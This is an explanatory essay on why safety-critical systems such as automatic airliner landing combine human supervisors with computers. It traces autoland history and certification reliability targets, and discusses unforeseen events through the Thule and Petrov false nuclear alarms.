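# Why safety-critical systems combine people and computers

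## What a human-computer hybrid is

A human-computer hybrid is a system in which a computer does part of the controlling or deciding and a person does the rest. Nuclear power stations and airliners both run this way. A computer can land an airliner in fog on a properly equipped runway, including the touchdown, while two pilots sit at the controls and watch.

The usual reason given for keeping pilots is that designers cannot list in advance everything that might happen during a descent, so someone has to be present to work out what an unlisted event means. A long-standing argument against relying on pilots is that people make mistakes, and engineers automated much of the cockpit to prevent fatal ones. Both arguments use a few engineering terms.

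### The basic terms

Knight's 2002 survey, *Safety Critical Systems*, gives the usual definition of a safety-critical system as one whose failure might endanger life, cause substantial economic loss or do extensive environmental damage. For the question about pilots, it is enough to consider systems whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. These systems do not always look dangerous. On 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service switched from manual to computer dispatch across the whole city at once. The computer system worked at first but became almost useless as demand rose during the day. Knight sees good reason to think the resulting delays led to deaths or injuries.

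Before anyone builds such a system, its designers write a specification that describes the situations they expect the system to meet and what it must do in each. For a landing system, it might state how far the aircraft may stray from the approach path and what the computer must do if a radio signal disappears just above the runway. An unforeseen event is a situation that the specification omits or covers wrongly. When the specification is wrong, software can carry out every instruction correctly and still do the wrong thing. Knight traces many serious failures to defective specifications.

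When an unforeseen event occurs, someone has to work out what is happening by interpreting signals whose meaning the specification does not settle. Operators at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan faced an extreme case in March 2011. An earthquake and tsunami had cut power to several reactors, leaving the operators unable to monitor or control their cooling. The written procedures no longer applied. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes how the operators connected car batteries to sensors to find out what state the plant was in.

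A supervisor is a person who watches an automated system and may step in. A handover is a transfer of control between the computer and the person, as when a pilot switches off the autopilot and flies the last part of an approach by hand. In an override, the person or the computer cancels what the other is doing. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the example of a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the door-open button to reverse the automatic closing. Computers can also override people. In normal operation, the flight computers of the Airbus A320 stop the pilot from banking the aircraft beyond a fixed angle, however far the pilot moves the stick.

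### The control loop and the person's place in it

A control loop repeatedly senses, decides and acts. On an approach, a radio beam from the ground marks a gentle slope down to the runway, and receivers on board measure how far the aircraft is above or below that slope. If the aircraft is ten metres low, the autopilot computes a correction, raises the nose a little and measures again. If the aircraft is now six metres low, the next correction is smaller, and after several more rounds the error is close to zero.

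Because a control loop repeats, it can correct for some events that nobody predicted. An unexpected gust shows up as a new error, and the loop removes the error without any record of what caused it. The loop cannot cope with trouble that its sensors do not measure, or with a sensor that is wrong. On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam with a faulty radio altimeter, the instrument that measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, received the false reading and reduced power below what the approach needed. The aircraft stalled, and the crew failed to recover it.

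Sheridan and Hennessy, who edited a workshop report for the US National Research Council, use "supervisory control" in its strict sense for systems in which the computer runs such a loop by itself. The person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives information back. They divide the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. The work is intermittent and involves more thinking than handling. During a landing, for example, the pilots choose the approach, enter it, watch the aircraft fly it, break it off if it goes wrong, and plan the next one a little better.

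Within that arrangement a person can hold any of three positions:

- **Approving each action.** The computer proposes, and nothing happens until the person agrees. An A320 flying a programmed route will not start down from cruising height until the pilot tells it to.
- **Watching, with the power to step in.** The computer acts unless somebody stops it, as an autopilot does on the approach.
- **Setting goals only.** The person gives a driverless train its timetable, say, and the computer chooses and carries out the actions without anyone watching each one.

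These positions differ in what happens if the person falls asleep. The aircraft waiting for approval stays level. The aircraft on approach keeps descending, whether or not it should. The train keeps to its timetable, as its design doesn't rely on the person being awake.

Writers often call the approver a "human in the loop" and the watcher a "human on the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that these phrases obscure more than they explain, because "loop" has two meanings. In a control loop, a person's decision changes what the machine does, while in an information loop the person is only told about it, as when a colleague promises to keep someone "in the loop". They write mainly about software that helps make decisions about people, where they think the loop metaphor does not fit at all. An aircraft does have a control loop, but the distinction still matters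 there because a pilot who can read every instrument but has no time left to act is only in the information loop.

The European Union's aviation safety agency has come to a similar view. In September, EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic when things go wrong as well as when they go right. On EASA's scale for artificial intelligence in aviation, level 0 software gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision, level 1 software assists people, and level 2 software acts automatically under human oversight. At level 3, a person has little or no chance to intervene as events unfold. Guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends to level 3, including operations in which the person is somewhere else or not present at all.

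### Four stages of one landing

A single number leaves out a good deal about how automated a landing is. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree.

On the same approach in fog, gathering information means picking up the radio beams and measuring height and speed. Analysing it means working out from those measurements that the aircraft is, for example, ten metres low, drifting left and a little fast. Deciding includes small choices, such as how far to raise the nose, and large ones, such as whether to land. Acting means moving the control surfaces and the throttles. In an automatic landing, the computer does nearly all of the gathering, analysing and acting and makes the small decisions, while the crew keeps much of the decision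 about whether to land.

In other hybrids, the computer decides and the person acts. A flight director, for example, is a cockpit display that shows the pilot which way to steer and how much. The pilot flies the aircraft by hand, but the computer gathers and analyses the information and makes the steering decisions. In 1973 a Delta Air Lines DC-9 struck a sea wall short of the runway at Boston in poor visibility. Its crew had probably followed a flight director that was in the wrong mode, without checking it closely enough against the raw readings of the radio beams.

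How much hands-on work a person does is a poor guide to how much they decide. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. When steering is automated, for example, the pilot has to monitor it.

### Failure probabilities as powers of ten

Engineers use powers of ten to express how rarely a system may fail. The expression 10⁻³ means one in a thousand, 10⁻⁶ one in a million and 10⁻⁹ one in a billion. The unit also matters. Aircraft designers usually count failures per flight hour, while designers of emergency shutdown systems count failures per demand, meaning each time the system is needed.

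Feary and Roth reproduce a scale that attaches words to these numbers for US airspace:

| Term | Probability per operation or hour | Roughly how often |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10⁻³ or more | at least once in 1,000 hours |
| Probable | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | once in 1,000 to 100,000 hours |
| Remote | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | once in 100,000 to 10 million hours |
| Extremely remote | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | once in 10 million to 1 billion hours |
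| Extremely improbable | less than 10⁻⁹ | less than once in 1 billion hours |

The last row has legal force. The American rule for airliner systems, reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires that every catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and that none can result from a single failure. According to the training firm Sassofia (2024), "extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to occur during the working life of all aircraft of one type. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour fits this definition. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years log 90 million hours, so the expected number of failures across the fleet is 0.09 at 10⁻⁹ per hour and nine at 10⁻⁷.

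The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing a limit on the overall accident rate among individual failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the overall aim is less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If we assume that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, an equal share for each is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If there were 1,000 such conditions, each meeting its 10⁻⁹ target, the total would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the limit. The calculation also omits any condition that no one has thought of.

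Designers reach such small numbers by multiplying probabilities. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. If the two computers run the same faulty software, their failures are no longer independent. One situation can make both fail, and the probability may be back near 10⁻⁵. This is why Boeing gave the 777's main flight control system three channels, each with three lanes that use different processors and different compilers, the programs that translate software into machine instructions.

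Nobody can confirm these figures by observing a system in operation. A thousand copies running continuously would need about 114 years to log a billion hours, and Knight calls testing at this level of dependability impossible. Even far looser targets can be hard to verify. The shutdown system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. It passed only 48 per cent of its test cases, and for many of the rest nobody could determine whether it had passed.

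Engineers cannot calculate a probability for every danger. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so many different events can lead passengers to evacuate an aircraft that no one can calculate a probability for the failure conditions of escape equipment and emergency lighting. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

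### Three kinds of unforeseen event

Unforeseen events here include those that designers considered but judged too rare to design for, because the computer has no instructions for them either. Regulators have long accepted such omissions. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), FAA guidance that the agency has since replaced, allowed a manufacturer to disregard a combination of failures on the same flight if it could show the combination to be extremely improbable. Otherwise, the manufacturer had to assume that further failures would follow the first.

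Designers missed other events that they could have known about. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because part of the ground software used the wrong system of units. Somebody had made an assumption about the units, and nobody checked it. The investigators recommended that the next Mars mission verify its units. Knight thinks this was sound advice but the wrong lesson, because the next mistaken assumption will be about something else, and no simple checklist can catch them all. The Amsterdam crash is a less clear-cut example. Boeing knew about the altimeter fault and had even advised against using the associated autothrottle for an approach when an altimeter had failed. But it did not regard the fault as a safety hazard, so it did not address it through training or stronger alerts.

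Some events are unknowable when a system is designed. An engineer designing a radio altimeter in the 1970s could not have known that, some fifty years later, the United States would sell nearby radio frequencies to mobile-phone companies, whose masts might interfere with the altimeter's readings. By the time of the sale, the danger was knowable, and aircraft were still flying with altimeters of older design. Whether an event was unknowable therefore depends on the date in question. Hindsight makes this harder to judge, because after an accident almost anything looks as if someone should have foreseen it.

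The differences matter because a pilot is only one possible remedy. Stricter thresholds would bring more rare events into the specification, though with drawbacks, and better engineering would catch more of the missed ones. Neither helps with an event that was unknowable when the designers finished their work. Something present at the time has to interpret such an event, and the case for a person is strongest here.

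### Two claims about the person

One claim is that people are needed to handle what designers did not foresee. Sheridan and Hennessy reported in 1984 the prevailing belief that a human supervisor did far better than any computer in non-routine circumstances, partly because engineers could not put the system's goals and behaviour into equations for such cases. Bainbridge (1983) noted the irony that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its operator's contribution may be. If so, the person should matter less where the specification covers nearly everything. Consistent with this, Feary and Roth report considerable success for automation in settings that designers can describe and control well, such as driverless trains.

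Removing the pilot from an aircraft would not remove human error, even if people are a main source of failure, as the rival claim holds. The psychologist James Reason, quoted in Dawes (2013), argued that automation moves error from the operator to the designer, the maintenance staff and the supervisor who must deal with the automation's failures. On that view, an aircraft with no pilot still depends on people, all of whom did their work before the trouble began or are doing it from somewhere else. Feary and Roth do not deny that people make errors, but they think designers too often treat people as the "weak link" and overlook their ability to adapt.

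Accident totals are not enough to show which of the two claims is right. Feary and Roth cite a Boeing count of 75 fatal accidents to commercial jets between 2003 and 2012. In most of them, no major component failed and the aircraft's systems worked as designed. A defender of pilots can conclude that the systems followed specifications that were wrong for the situation, while a critic of pilots can conclude that crews lost sound aircraft. Choosing between these readings requires the details of each flight, as well as information about flights missing from the count, on which something went wrong and the crew corrected it.

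## Automatic landing since 1945 and what the crew still decides

Engineers developed automatic landing because pilots could not land safely in fog. The pilots stayed on board, so regulators had to set a limit on how often the equipment could stop working close to the ground. That limit, combined with a target for fatal accidents, implies how reliable the pilot must be.

### How Britain chose automatic landing

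During the Second World War, British bombers sometimes returned at dawn to find fog over every airfield, and aircraft and crews were lost. In 1945 and 1946 the government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) to work on the problem.

Taylor's *Automatic Blind Landing* (1945) set out the unit's reasoning. With the radio beams of the time, a skilful pilot could bring an aircraft down to 200 or 250 feet, about 1,200 yards short of the touchdown point. From there the pilot had to see the ground. One idea was to show the pilot a picture of the runway on a screen, but Taylor doubted that radio could produce one. The wavelength had to be short enough for a reasonably sized aerial to give a sharp image but long enough to pass through any weather, and there might be no such wavelength.

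BLEU therefore looked at what a pilot does in a blind landing. The pilot combines readings from gyroscopes on board with radio signals from the ground and moves the controls accordingly. Taylor thought giving that job to a machine was a logical step, but left open whether a "black box" working to fixed laws could replace the pilot.

Across 100 early automatic approaches to an emergency landing strip, the average error from the centreline was 21 yards (19 metres). On a modern runway 45 metres wide, an aircraft that far off centre would have the wheels on one side close to the edge or over it.

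By 1950 BLEU had a complete system flying in a small transport aircraft, and by October 1958 it had made more than 2,000 automatic landings. According to McManus's *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques*, the unit needed only an extended version of a standard autopilot, a radio altimeter and an automatic throttle. In *Blind Landing* (1959), BLEU's superintendent, Charnley, reported that the system performed much better than pilots landing by hand in good visibility. Charnley thought the remaining problem for airline use was safety and reliability. The system had a single channel, meaning one autopilot and no spare, so it could not keep working after a fault.

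American officials had preferred to give pilots better instruments and leave the flying to them. In 1961 the FAA sent a Douglas DC-7 to Britain, where BLEU fitted it with the automatic system. After further tests in the United States, the FAA supported automatic landing.

Neither country planned to remove the crew. In *Automatic Landing*, Majendie (1963) predicted that the new equipment would change neither the number of crew nor airline pilots' basic responsibilities. Majendie worked for Smiths, which made the autopilot for the Hawker Siddeley Trident, and so had a reason to reassure airlines, but the prediction has held up well. Cockpit crews have since shrunk from three to two, but that was because other equipment took over the flight engineer's work.

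### Clearing the Trident and the Caravelle

Regulators classify landings in poor visibility by decision height, the height by which the pilot must see enough to continue or else abandon the landing. It is 200 feet or more in Category I and between 100 and 200 feet in Category II. In Category III it is below 100 feet, or there is no decision height. Category III long had subdivisions, with IIIB allowing thicker fog than IIIA, until the International Civil Aviation Organization dropped them from its all-weather manual, *Doc 9365* (2024).

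Britain's Air Registration Board approved the Trident's equipment in stages, beginning with the flare, the levelling-off just before touchdown. The Board approved automatic flares on 3 June 1965, and a week later eighty passengers flying into Heathrow became the first in the world to experience one on a scheduled flight, as *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965) reported. Three years later, the Board's requirements were still technical notes and working drafts because it was reluctant to invent arbitrary rules for something so new, according to *II—Autolanding and Safety* (1968). The current European rulebook, EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022), is 176 pages long.

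A Trident made a trial landing at Heathrow in Category IIIB conditions on 4 November 1966, according to a contributor to *Trident autoland*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe. The same contributor says the Board cleared automatic landings in Category II in February 1968, Category IIIA in May 1972 and Category IIIB in 1975. For the first four years, then, the captain could still check the landing by eye. *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) explains that the captain had to see the runway from at least 100 feet to monitor the last part of the landing.

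The French Caravelle was the first to reach Category III, years before the Trident. The same forum discussion dates its approval to early 1967, after 3,500 automatic touchdowns, while other accounts give 1968.

### One automatic landing, step by step

An automatic landing starts with the instrument landing system, a pair of radio transmitters on the ground. The localizer stands beyond the far end of the runway and marks its centreline. The glide slope stands beside the runway and marks a descent path, usually at three degrees. Each transmitter sends out two overlapping beams, one carrying a tone of 90 cycles per second and the other a tone of 150. On the correct path, the aircraft's receiver picks up both tones equally. If the aircraft drifts left of the centreline, the localizer's 90-cycle tone becomes stronger and the autopilot steers right. If the aircraft rises above the descent path,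 the glide slope's 90-cycle tone becomes stronger and the autopilot lowers the nose.

The crew tunes the receivers, sets the autopilot to follow the beams, and lowers the flaps and wheels. The autothrottle holds the speed. At 140 knots on a three-degree path, the aircraft descends about 12 feet every second.

If the autopilot followed the glide slope all the way down, the aircraft would hit the runway at that rate. At about 50 feet it therefore stops using the glide slope and begins the flare, guided by the radio altimeter. Taylor described an early rule for this:

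H + k × (dH/dt) = 0

Here H is the height, dH/dt is the rate at which it changes, and k is a fixed time. The rule makes the rate of descent proportional to the height. Taylor's team found that a k of about 4.5 seconds worked best. With that value, the aircraft descends at 12 feet per second at a height of 54 feet, six at 27 feet, and two at nine feet, which was the rate Taylor wanted at touchdown.

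Such a curve flattens out and never quite reaches its target height, so designers set the target slightly below the runway. If the target is nine feet below the surface, the flare starts 45 feet above the runway and the wheels touch about eight seconds later, at two feet per second. Taylor noted that pilots landing by eye followed a similar curve with a k of only about 1.5 seconds, so they levelled off later and more sharply.

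Automatic landing depends heavily on the radio altimeter. In 1970 a British minister told Parliament that the Air Registration Board was unlikely to approve any automatic landing system without one (Hansard, *Air Safety*). But a radio altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below the aircraft, which may be a hillside or the sea just before the runway. Manufacturers therefore have to examine how the system behaves over uneven ground, such as a sea wall six metres high or a runway on top of a hill.

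During the flare, the system closes the throttles and, in a crosswind, aligns the nose with the runway. On aircraft equipped for automatic rollout, it then follows the localizer along the centreline as the aircraft slows. The pilots select reverse thrust and switch off the autopilot before they taxi off the runway.

### How accurately the system must land

A system can land badly without any part of it failing, because of a gust or an awkward combination of weight and wind. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets limits for the touchdown and gives acceptable probabilities of exceeding each one:

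| Limit | All conditions varying as expected | One condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touching down less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touching down more than 823 m past the start | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ (for 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load on the structure above its design limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touching the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

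The 21-metre limit assumes a runway 45 metres wide, so an aircraft exactly on the limit still has 1.5 metres of runway beyond its outer wheels. An error of 19 metres, Taylor's average, is now close to a one-in-a-million event.

An aircraft can exceed a limit without having an accident. One that touches down 50 metres past the start of the runway has broken the first limit but may stop normally. If the five events never overlapped, the probabilities in the first column would add up to about 4.1 in a million landings, or 41 times the old British target of one fatal accident in ten million. To meet that target, no more than about one in 41 of these landings could be fatal, even if nothing else ever caused a death.

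Manufacturers typically make about 100 test landings, which is far too few to reveal an event that happens once in a million landings. They estimate the probabilities of such events from simulations, and use the test landings to check that the simulation behaves like the aircraft. This check is sometimes incomplete because test crews cannot control the wind. If they don't encounter the strongest wind for which the manufacturer wants approval, EASA may accept four landings in at least 80 per cent of that wind speed, provided that the results leave good margins.

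The simulations vary the aircraft's flap setting, weight and balance, as well as the wind, the radio beams and equipment tolerances. These conditions are a large part of the specification for an automatic landing, and the one-in-a-million figures apply only to them.

### Fail-passive and fail-operational systems

A fail-passive system disconnects after a fault without upsetting the aircraft, and the pilot must then act. The simplest design compares the results of two channels. If the results differ, the system cannot identify the faulty channel, so both disconnect.

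EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) and the rules that follow it set the standard for Category III. A fail-passive system may lose control below decision height no more than once in 1,000 approaches. Unless a fault is extremely remote, the system must detect and neutralise it before it noticeably disturbs the flight path. The pilot must also learn of the fault immediately. EASA's *Decision No. 2003/6/RM of the Executive Director of the Agency* (2003), an earlier edition of the rules, required an immediate audible warning, unlike any other in the cockpit, whenever the pilot must take over at once.

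A fail-operational system can complete the landing after any single fault. The Trident had three channels, so when one disagreed, the other two could outvote it. EASA requires the probability of losing such a system completely below alert height to be "extremely remote", which on the usual scale means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. Suppose each of three channels had one chance in 10,000 of failing during the last part of a landing. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing at least two would be about three in 100 million, which is within that range. After one channel fails, the remaining two can only compare results, so EASA requires the system to behave as a fail-passive one from then on.

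The British VC10 airliner showed that redundant autopilots do not always fail independently. It had two autopilots, each with its own monitor, and the second was meant to take over if the first failed. According to Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10*, the second was very often slightly out of step with the first, so the changeover caused a jolt that made the second disconnect as well. EASA now requires special precautions against channels disconnecting together.

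The VC10 and the Trident also had "nuisance disconnects", in which the automatic landing equipment disconnected without good reason. A monitor that reacts to smaller disagreements catches real faults sooner but also produces more false alarms. Even a false alarm leaves the pilot to land the aircraft if it happens close to the ground. British Airways abandoned automatic landing in the VC10 in 1973, partly because the disconnect rate never became acceptable for Category III.

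### Decision height and alert height

The 2003 rules define decision height as the height of the wheels above the runway by which the pilot must start a go-around, a climb away for another attempt, unless the pilot has seen enough outside and judged from it that the aircraft's position and path are good enough to land safely. In Category III, decision height is typically 50 feet with a fail-passive system and 15 to 20 feet with a fail-operational system, if that system uses a decision height. According to the training site Aviation Thrust, the pilot must see at least three consecutive runway or approach lights, and keep them in view, to make a fail-passive landing.

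Alert height depends on the equipment, not on what the crew can see, and it applies only to fail-operational systems. The Royal Thai Air Force defines it as the height above which the crew breaks off a Category III approach if a redundant part of the landing system, or the relevant ground equipment, fails. Below it, the crew can normally let the landing continue after a single fault, because the remaining channels can complete it. Alert height also makes the reliability target easier to meet. If every channel is working at 100 or 200 feet, the designers need to show only that the system will keep working for the short time left.

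With a fail-operational system and no decision height, the crew may see nothing of the runway before the wheels touch it. A fail-passive system needs a decision height because the pilot does the job of the missing backup channel and may have to take over at any moment. Regulators used to require fail-operational equipment whenever visibility along the runway was below 400 metres. Interest later grew in using simpler fail-passive autopilots in these conditions, partly because airlines could then use aircraft they already had.

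### How reliable the pilot has to be

The British target can be used to estimate how reliable that pilot must be. Lumsden describes it as a risk of less than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings. *The necessity for all weather operations* (1969), a report of an address by O. B. St John, then head of BLEU, gives the same figure and calls it "a higher level than yet attained".

Suppose that the autopilot lets go below decision height once in 1,000 landings, the most EASA allows for a fail-passive system. A fatal accident then requires the pilot to fail as well:

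10⁻³ × (probability that the pilot fails) ≤ 10⁻⁷

The pilot may therefore fail in no more than one handover in 10,000. This figure is only a rough estimate of the standard because it combines an old British target with a current European limit, and no rule sets it for pilots. EASA instead requires that a go-around after the autopilot disengages not demand "exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength".

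The estimate assumes that handovers use up the entire allowance for fatal accidents. If they could use only a tenth of it, with the rest left for bad touchdowns, blocked runways and other causes, the pilot could fail only once in 100,000 handovers. The estimate also assumes that every failure by the pilot kills someone, which is too pessimistic. If only one failure in ten did, and handovers still had the whole allowance, the pilot could fail once in 1,000 handovers.

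Another assumption, that whatever stopped the autopilot leaves the pilot's own chances unchanged, may be wrong. The same fault can remove the flight director, which shows the pilot where to steer, or the basic display of the aircraft's attitude and speed. EASA tells manufacturers to consider both possibilities. A violent gust could also be too strong for both the autopilot and the pilot to handle.

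The pilot must also be ready to take over. By Taylor's figures, the last 50 feet of a landing take eight to nine seconds, and the pilot has to notice the warning, understand it and act within that time. Pilots will get little experience of this in normal flying, because one who makes 20 automatic landings a year would meet a handover below decision height about once in 50 years, even with equipment that only just meets the limit. They have to practise in simulators, where they usually expect something to go wrong.

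It is very hard to check whether pilots achieve a failure rate of one in 10,000. EASA notes that manufacturers typically fly about ten manual go-arounds, with simulator tests where necessary. Ten successes in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in four. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successes in a row, or 2,500 hours in a simulator at five minutes per attempt.

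To measure pilots' reliability, BLEU commissioned the College of Aeronautics to design a test cockpit. *Pilot Reliability Investigation*, by Robertson and Mills, describes it in detail. A recorded voice told the pilot to carry out actions typical of the end of an automatic approach, such as setting the flaps or engaging the autothrottle. The equipment counted the actions demanded, the mistakes and the mistakes later corrected. The pilot first did nine actions with nothing else to do, then up to eight more while keeping a moving needle centred. The report shows that BLEU could build such a device, but it contains no results from pilots. The test would also have measured only how well pilots follow spoken instructions, which is easier than working out unprompted what has gone wrong.

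The same calculation shows that a fail-operational system, by contrast, would meet the British target even if the pilot failed every time, provided the probability of losing the whole system is no more than one in ten million. Such a system therefore hardly needs the pilot for the faults its designers have analysed.

The calculation omits some dangers. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* defines "landing system" in the Category III rules as only the equipment on board. EASA makes manufacturers consider failures of the ground transmitters separately, but the "extremely remote" figure does not include a lorry on the runway or a passing aircraft bending the radio beam.

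### What the crew decides

Before the approach, the crew decides whether conditions suit an automatic landing. The aircraft's flight manual sets many of the limits. The 2003 European rules, for instance, let the manual set higher wind limits for approaches with a decision height of 200 feet or more, if the pilot could rely on the view outside to notice the system performing badly. The manual also covers the airport's elevation and the equipment that must be working. The crew compares these requirements with the weather reports, the state of the aircraft and the runway. A weather report may be out of date by the time the aircraft arrives, so the crew has to judge whether it still holds.

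The crew must then find out whether the runway and its radio beams are protected. In his 1969 address, St John warned that aircraft taking off could disturb the beam for the aircraft behind them, and he expected larger airliners to make this worse. In fog, controllers keep aircraft and vehicles away from the transmitters and leave more space between arrivals. In good weather they may not, according to the flight-simulation website Fly Away Simulation. Crews who make automatic landings in clear weather, for training or to check the equipment, therefore need to ask the controller about protection or be ready to take over at once if the aircraft starts to wander. One aircraft did so at Munich in 2011, after a departing aircraft disturbed the localizer beam.

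Finally, the crew decides whether to go around, and can do so at any point down to touchdown. EASA requires a go-around to be safe from any of these heights, and an automatic go-around must keep working even if the ground transmitters shut down. Some reasons to go around are simple, such as a warning light or the absence of runway lights at decision height. Others depend on information the landing system lacks. For example, the autopilot cannot detect another aircraft on the runway and will land on top of it unless someone intervenes.

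Airliners carry reserve fuel so that they can divert to another airport. For Concorde, this reserve was likely to exceed 10 per cent of the aircraft's full weight, while the payload was only about 6 per cent. St John doubted that airlines could drop the reserve altogether, even with a landing system that never failed, because a blocked runway would still prevent the landing.

Engineers developed automatic landing for thick fog, when the crew can contribute least by looking out of the window. In the thickest fog, the pilots cannot see a blocked runway and rely on controllers, who may themselves rely on radar and radio reports. A controller may therefore be the one who spots an unforeseen event, while the pilots carry out the go-around.

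The crew must also leave a good automatic landing alone, because taking over could spoil it. The 2003 rules prohibit a working system from flying in an unusual way that is likely to make the pilot take over. Some aircraft have a backup display that projects guidance in front of the windscreen. EASA now requires that a fault in this display should not lead the pilot to switch off a healthy autopilot and follow the faulty display.

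Computers could eventually make any of these decisions. Garmin's emergency system for small aircraft, for example, chooses an airport and lands the plane there when the pilot can no longer fly.

### How often airlines use it

No one seems to have published a count of automatic landings across the world's airlines. Pilots who write about the subject commonly estimate that about one landing in a hundred, or fewer, is automatic. The share must vary a great deal between airlines, because some fly to foggy airports far more often than others.

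Only a small share of landings are automatic, mainly because pilots can see the runway on most flights. Early British use varied with where the airlines flew. British European Airways flew its Tridents to European cities where fog was common, and by 1980 they had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service. The VC10s of the British Overseas Airways Corporation flew largely to Africa and Asia, where fog was seldom a problem, and made about 3,500 before the airline stopped making them. Lumsden thinks this low use was almost certainly one of the main reasons for removing the equipment.

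Automatic landing also has requirements that a manual landing in clear weather does not. The aircraft, crew and runway must be approved for it, and the wind must be within limits. Controllers must leave more space between aircraft to protect the beams, so a busy airport handles fewer flights. Pilots also need to land by hand often enough to stay good at it.

European rules do not let manufacturers use the rarity of automatic landings to justify a higher risk in each one. The 2003 rules required an automatic landing to be at least as safe as a manual one, and did not allow manufacturers to reduce the probability of a failure by counting the landings that pilots make by hand. Without these requirements, a manufacturer might argue that a large risk in automatic landings was small when averaged over all landings. For example, if one landing in a hundred were automatic, and automatic landings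 were a hundred times as dangerous as manual ones, the overall accident rate would only about double.

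## The argument of 1984 and 1985 that designers always leave something out

The one-in-a-million figures for automatic landing cover only the winds, weights and radio beams that manufacturers put into their simulations. In the mid-1980s two computer scientists, Henry Thompson in Britain and Brian Cantwell Smith in the United States, argued that no such list of conditions could be complete. They were writing mainly about nuclear missiles. Military planners were considering "launch on warning", in which a country fires its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Both men opposed leaving that decision to a computer and discussed the same false alarm.

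### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The United States built a radar station at Thule in Greenland to watch for Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. Its radars searched two fan-shaped areas of sky, one above the other. The station started work around 1 October 1960. According to the US Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the rising moon entered the lower fan on 5 October and set off a level-five alarm, the highest level at the time, at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. The moon entered the upper fan about 20 minutes later.

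The radar could detect missiles up to about 3,000 miles away, while the moon is nearly a quarter of a million miles away. A radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return, which is about 0.03 seconds from 3,000 miles and 2.6 seconds from the moon. If the radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, a late echo of an old pulse can look like a prompt echo of a new one. Wright (2015) points out in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that nobody had considered the moon while designing the system.

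No one launched a counter-attack, but accounts differ about why. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, credits common sense at a hastily called conference. International tension was fairly low, the radar was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. A commentary in *Amerikai Magyar Szó* (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, says that the Canadian air marshal in charge that day asked where Khrushchev was, and that the answer made an attack seem inconceivable.

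The official histories give a more technical reason. According to ADC, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the system never predicted where any missiles would land. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret study for the US Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, also mentions the missing predictions. It adds that Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, dismissed the alarm too.

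Both explanations may be true, but they support different conclusions. If the missing predictions were enough to expose the error, a programmer could have written a rule to reject any alarm without them. If the officers knew the alarm was false because of Khrushchev's whereabouts, they relied on a fact that no radar measures and no designer would have thought to supply. The official explanation probably deserves more weight, because ADC's history draws on the command's own records, while Smith's account comes from newspaper stories. The Thule alarm is therefore good evidence that designers leave things out, but weaker evidence that only a person could have noticed the error.

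Engineers soon stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer. Then vehicles driving near the radar reflectors caused false alarms, as did signal generators technicians used for maintenance. Satellites and their fragments later triggered alarms in both fans until engineers modified the system again in July 1961. Engineers could easily remove each cause once it had produced an alarm.

### Petrov's judgement, 1983

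Soviet designers knew that reflected sunlight might fool a satellite looking for the flames of missile engines. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that they therefore had their satellites watch the edge of the Earth at a glancing angle, where a climbing missile would stand out against black space. On 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected much more sunlight. This may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service the previous December.

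Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs what happened next. The computer reported one missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. The duty crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, also had a picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches. He reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false.

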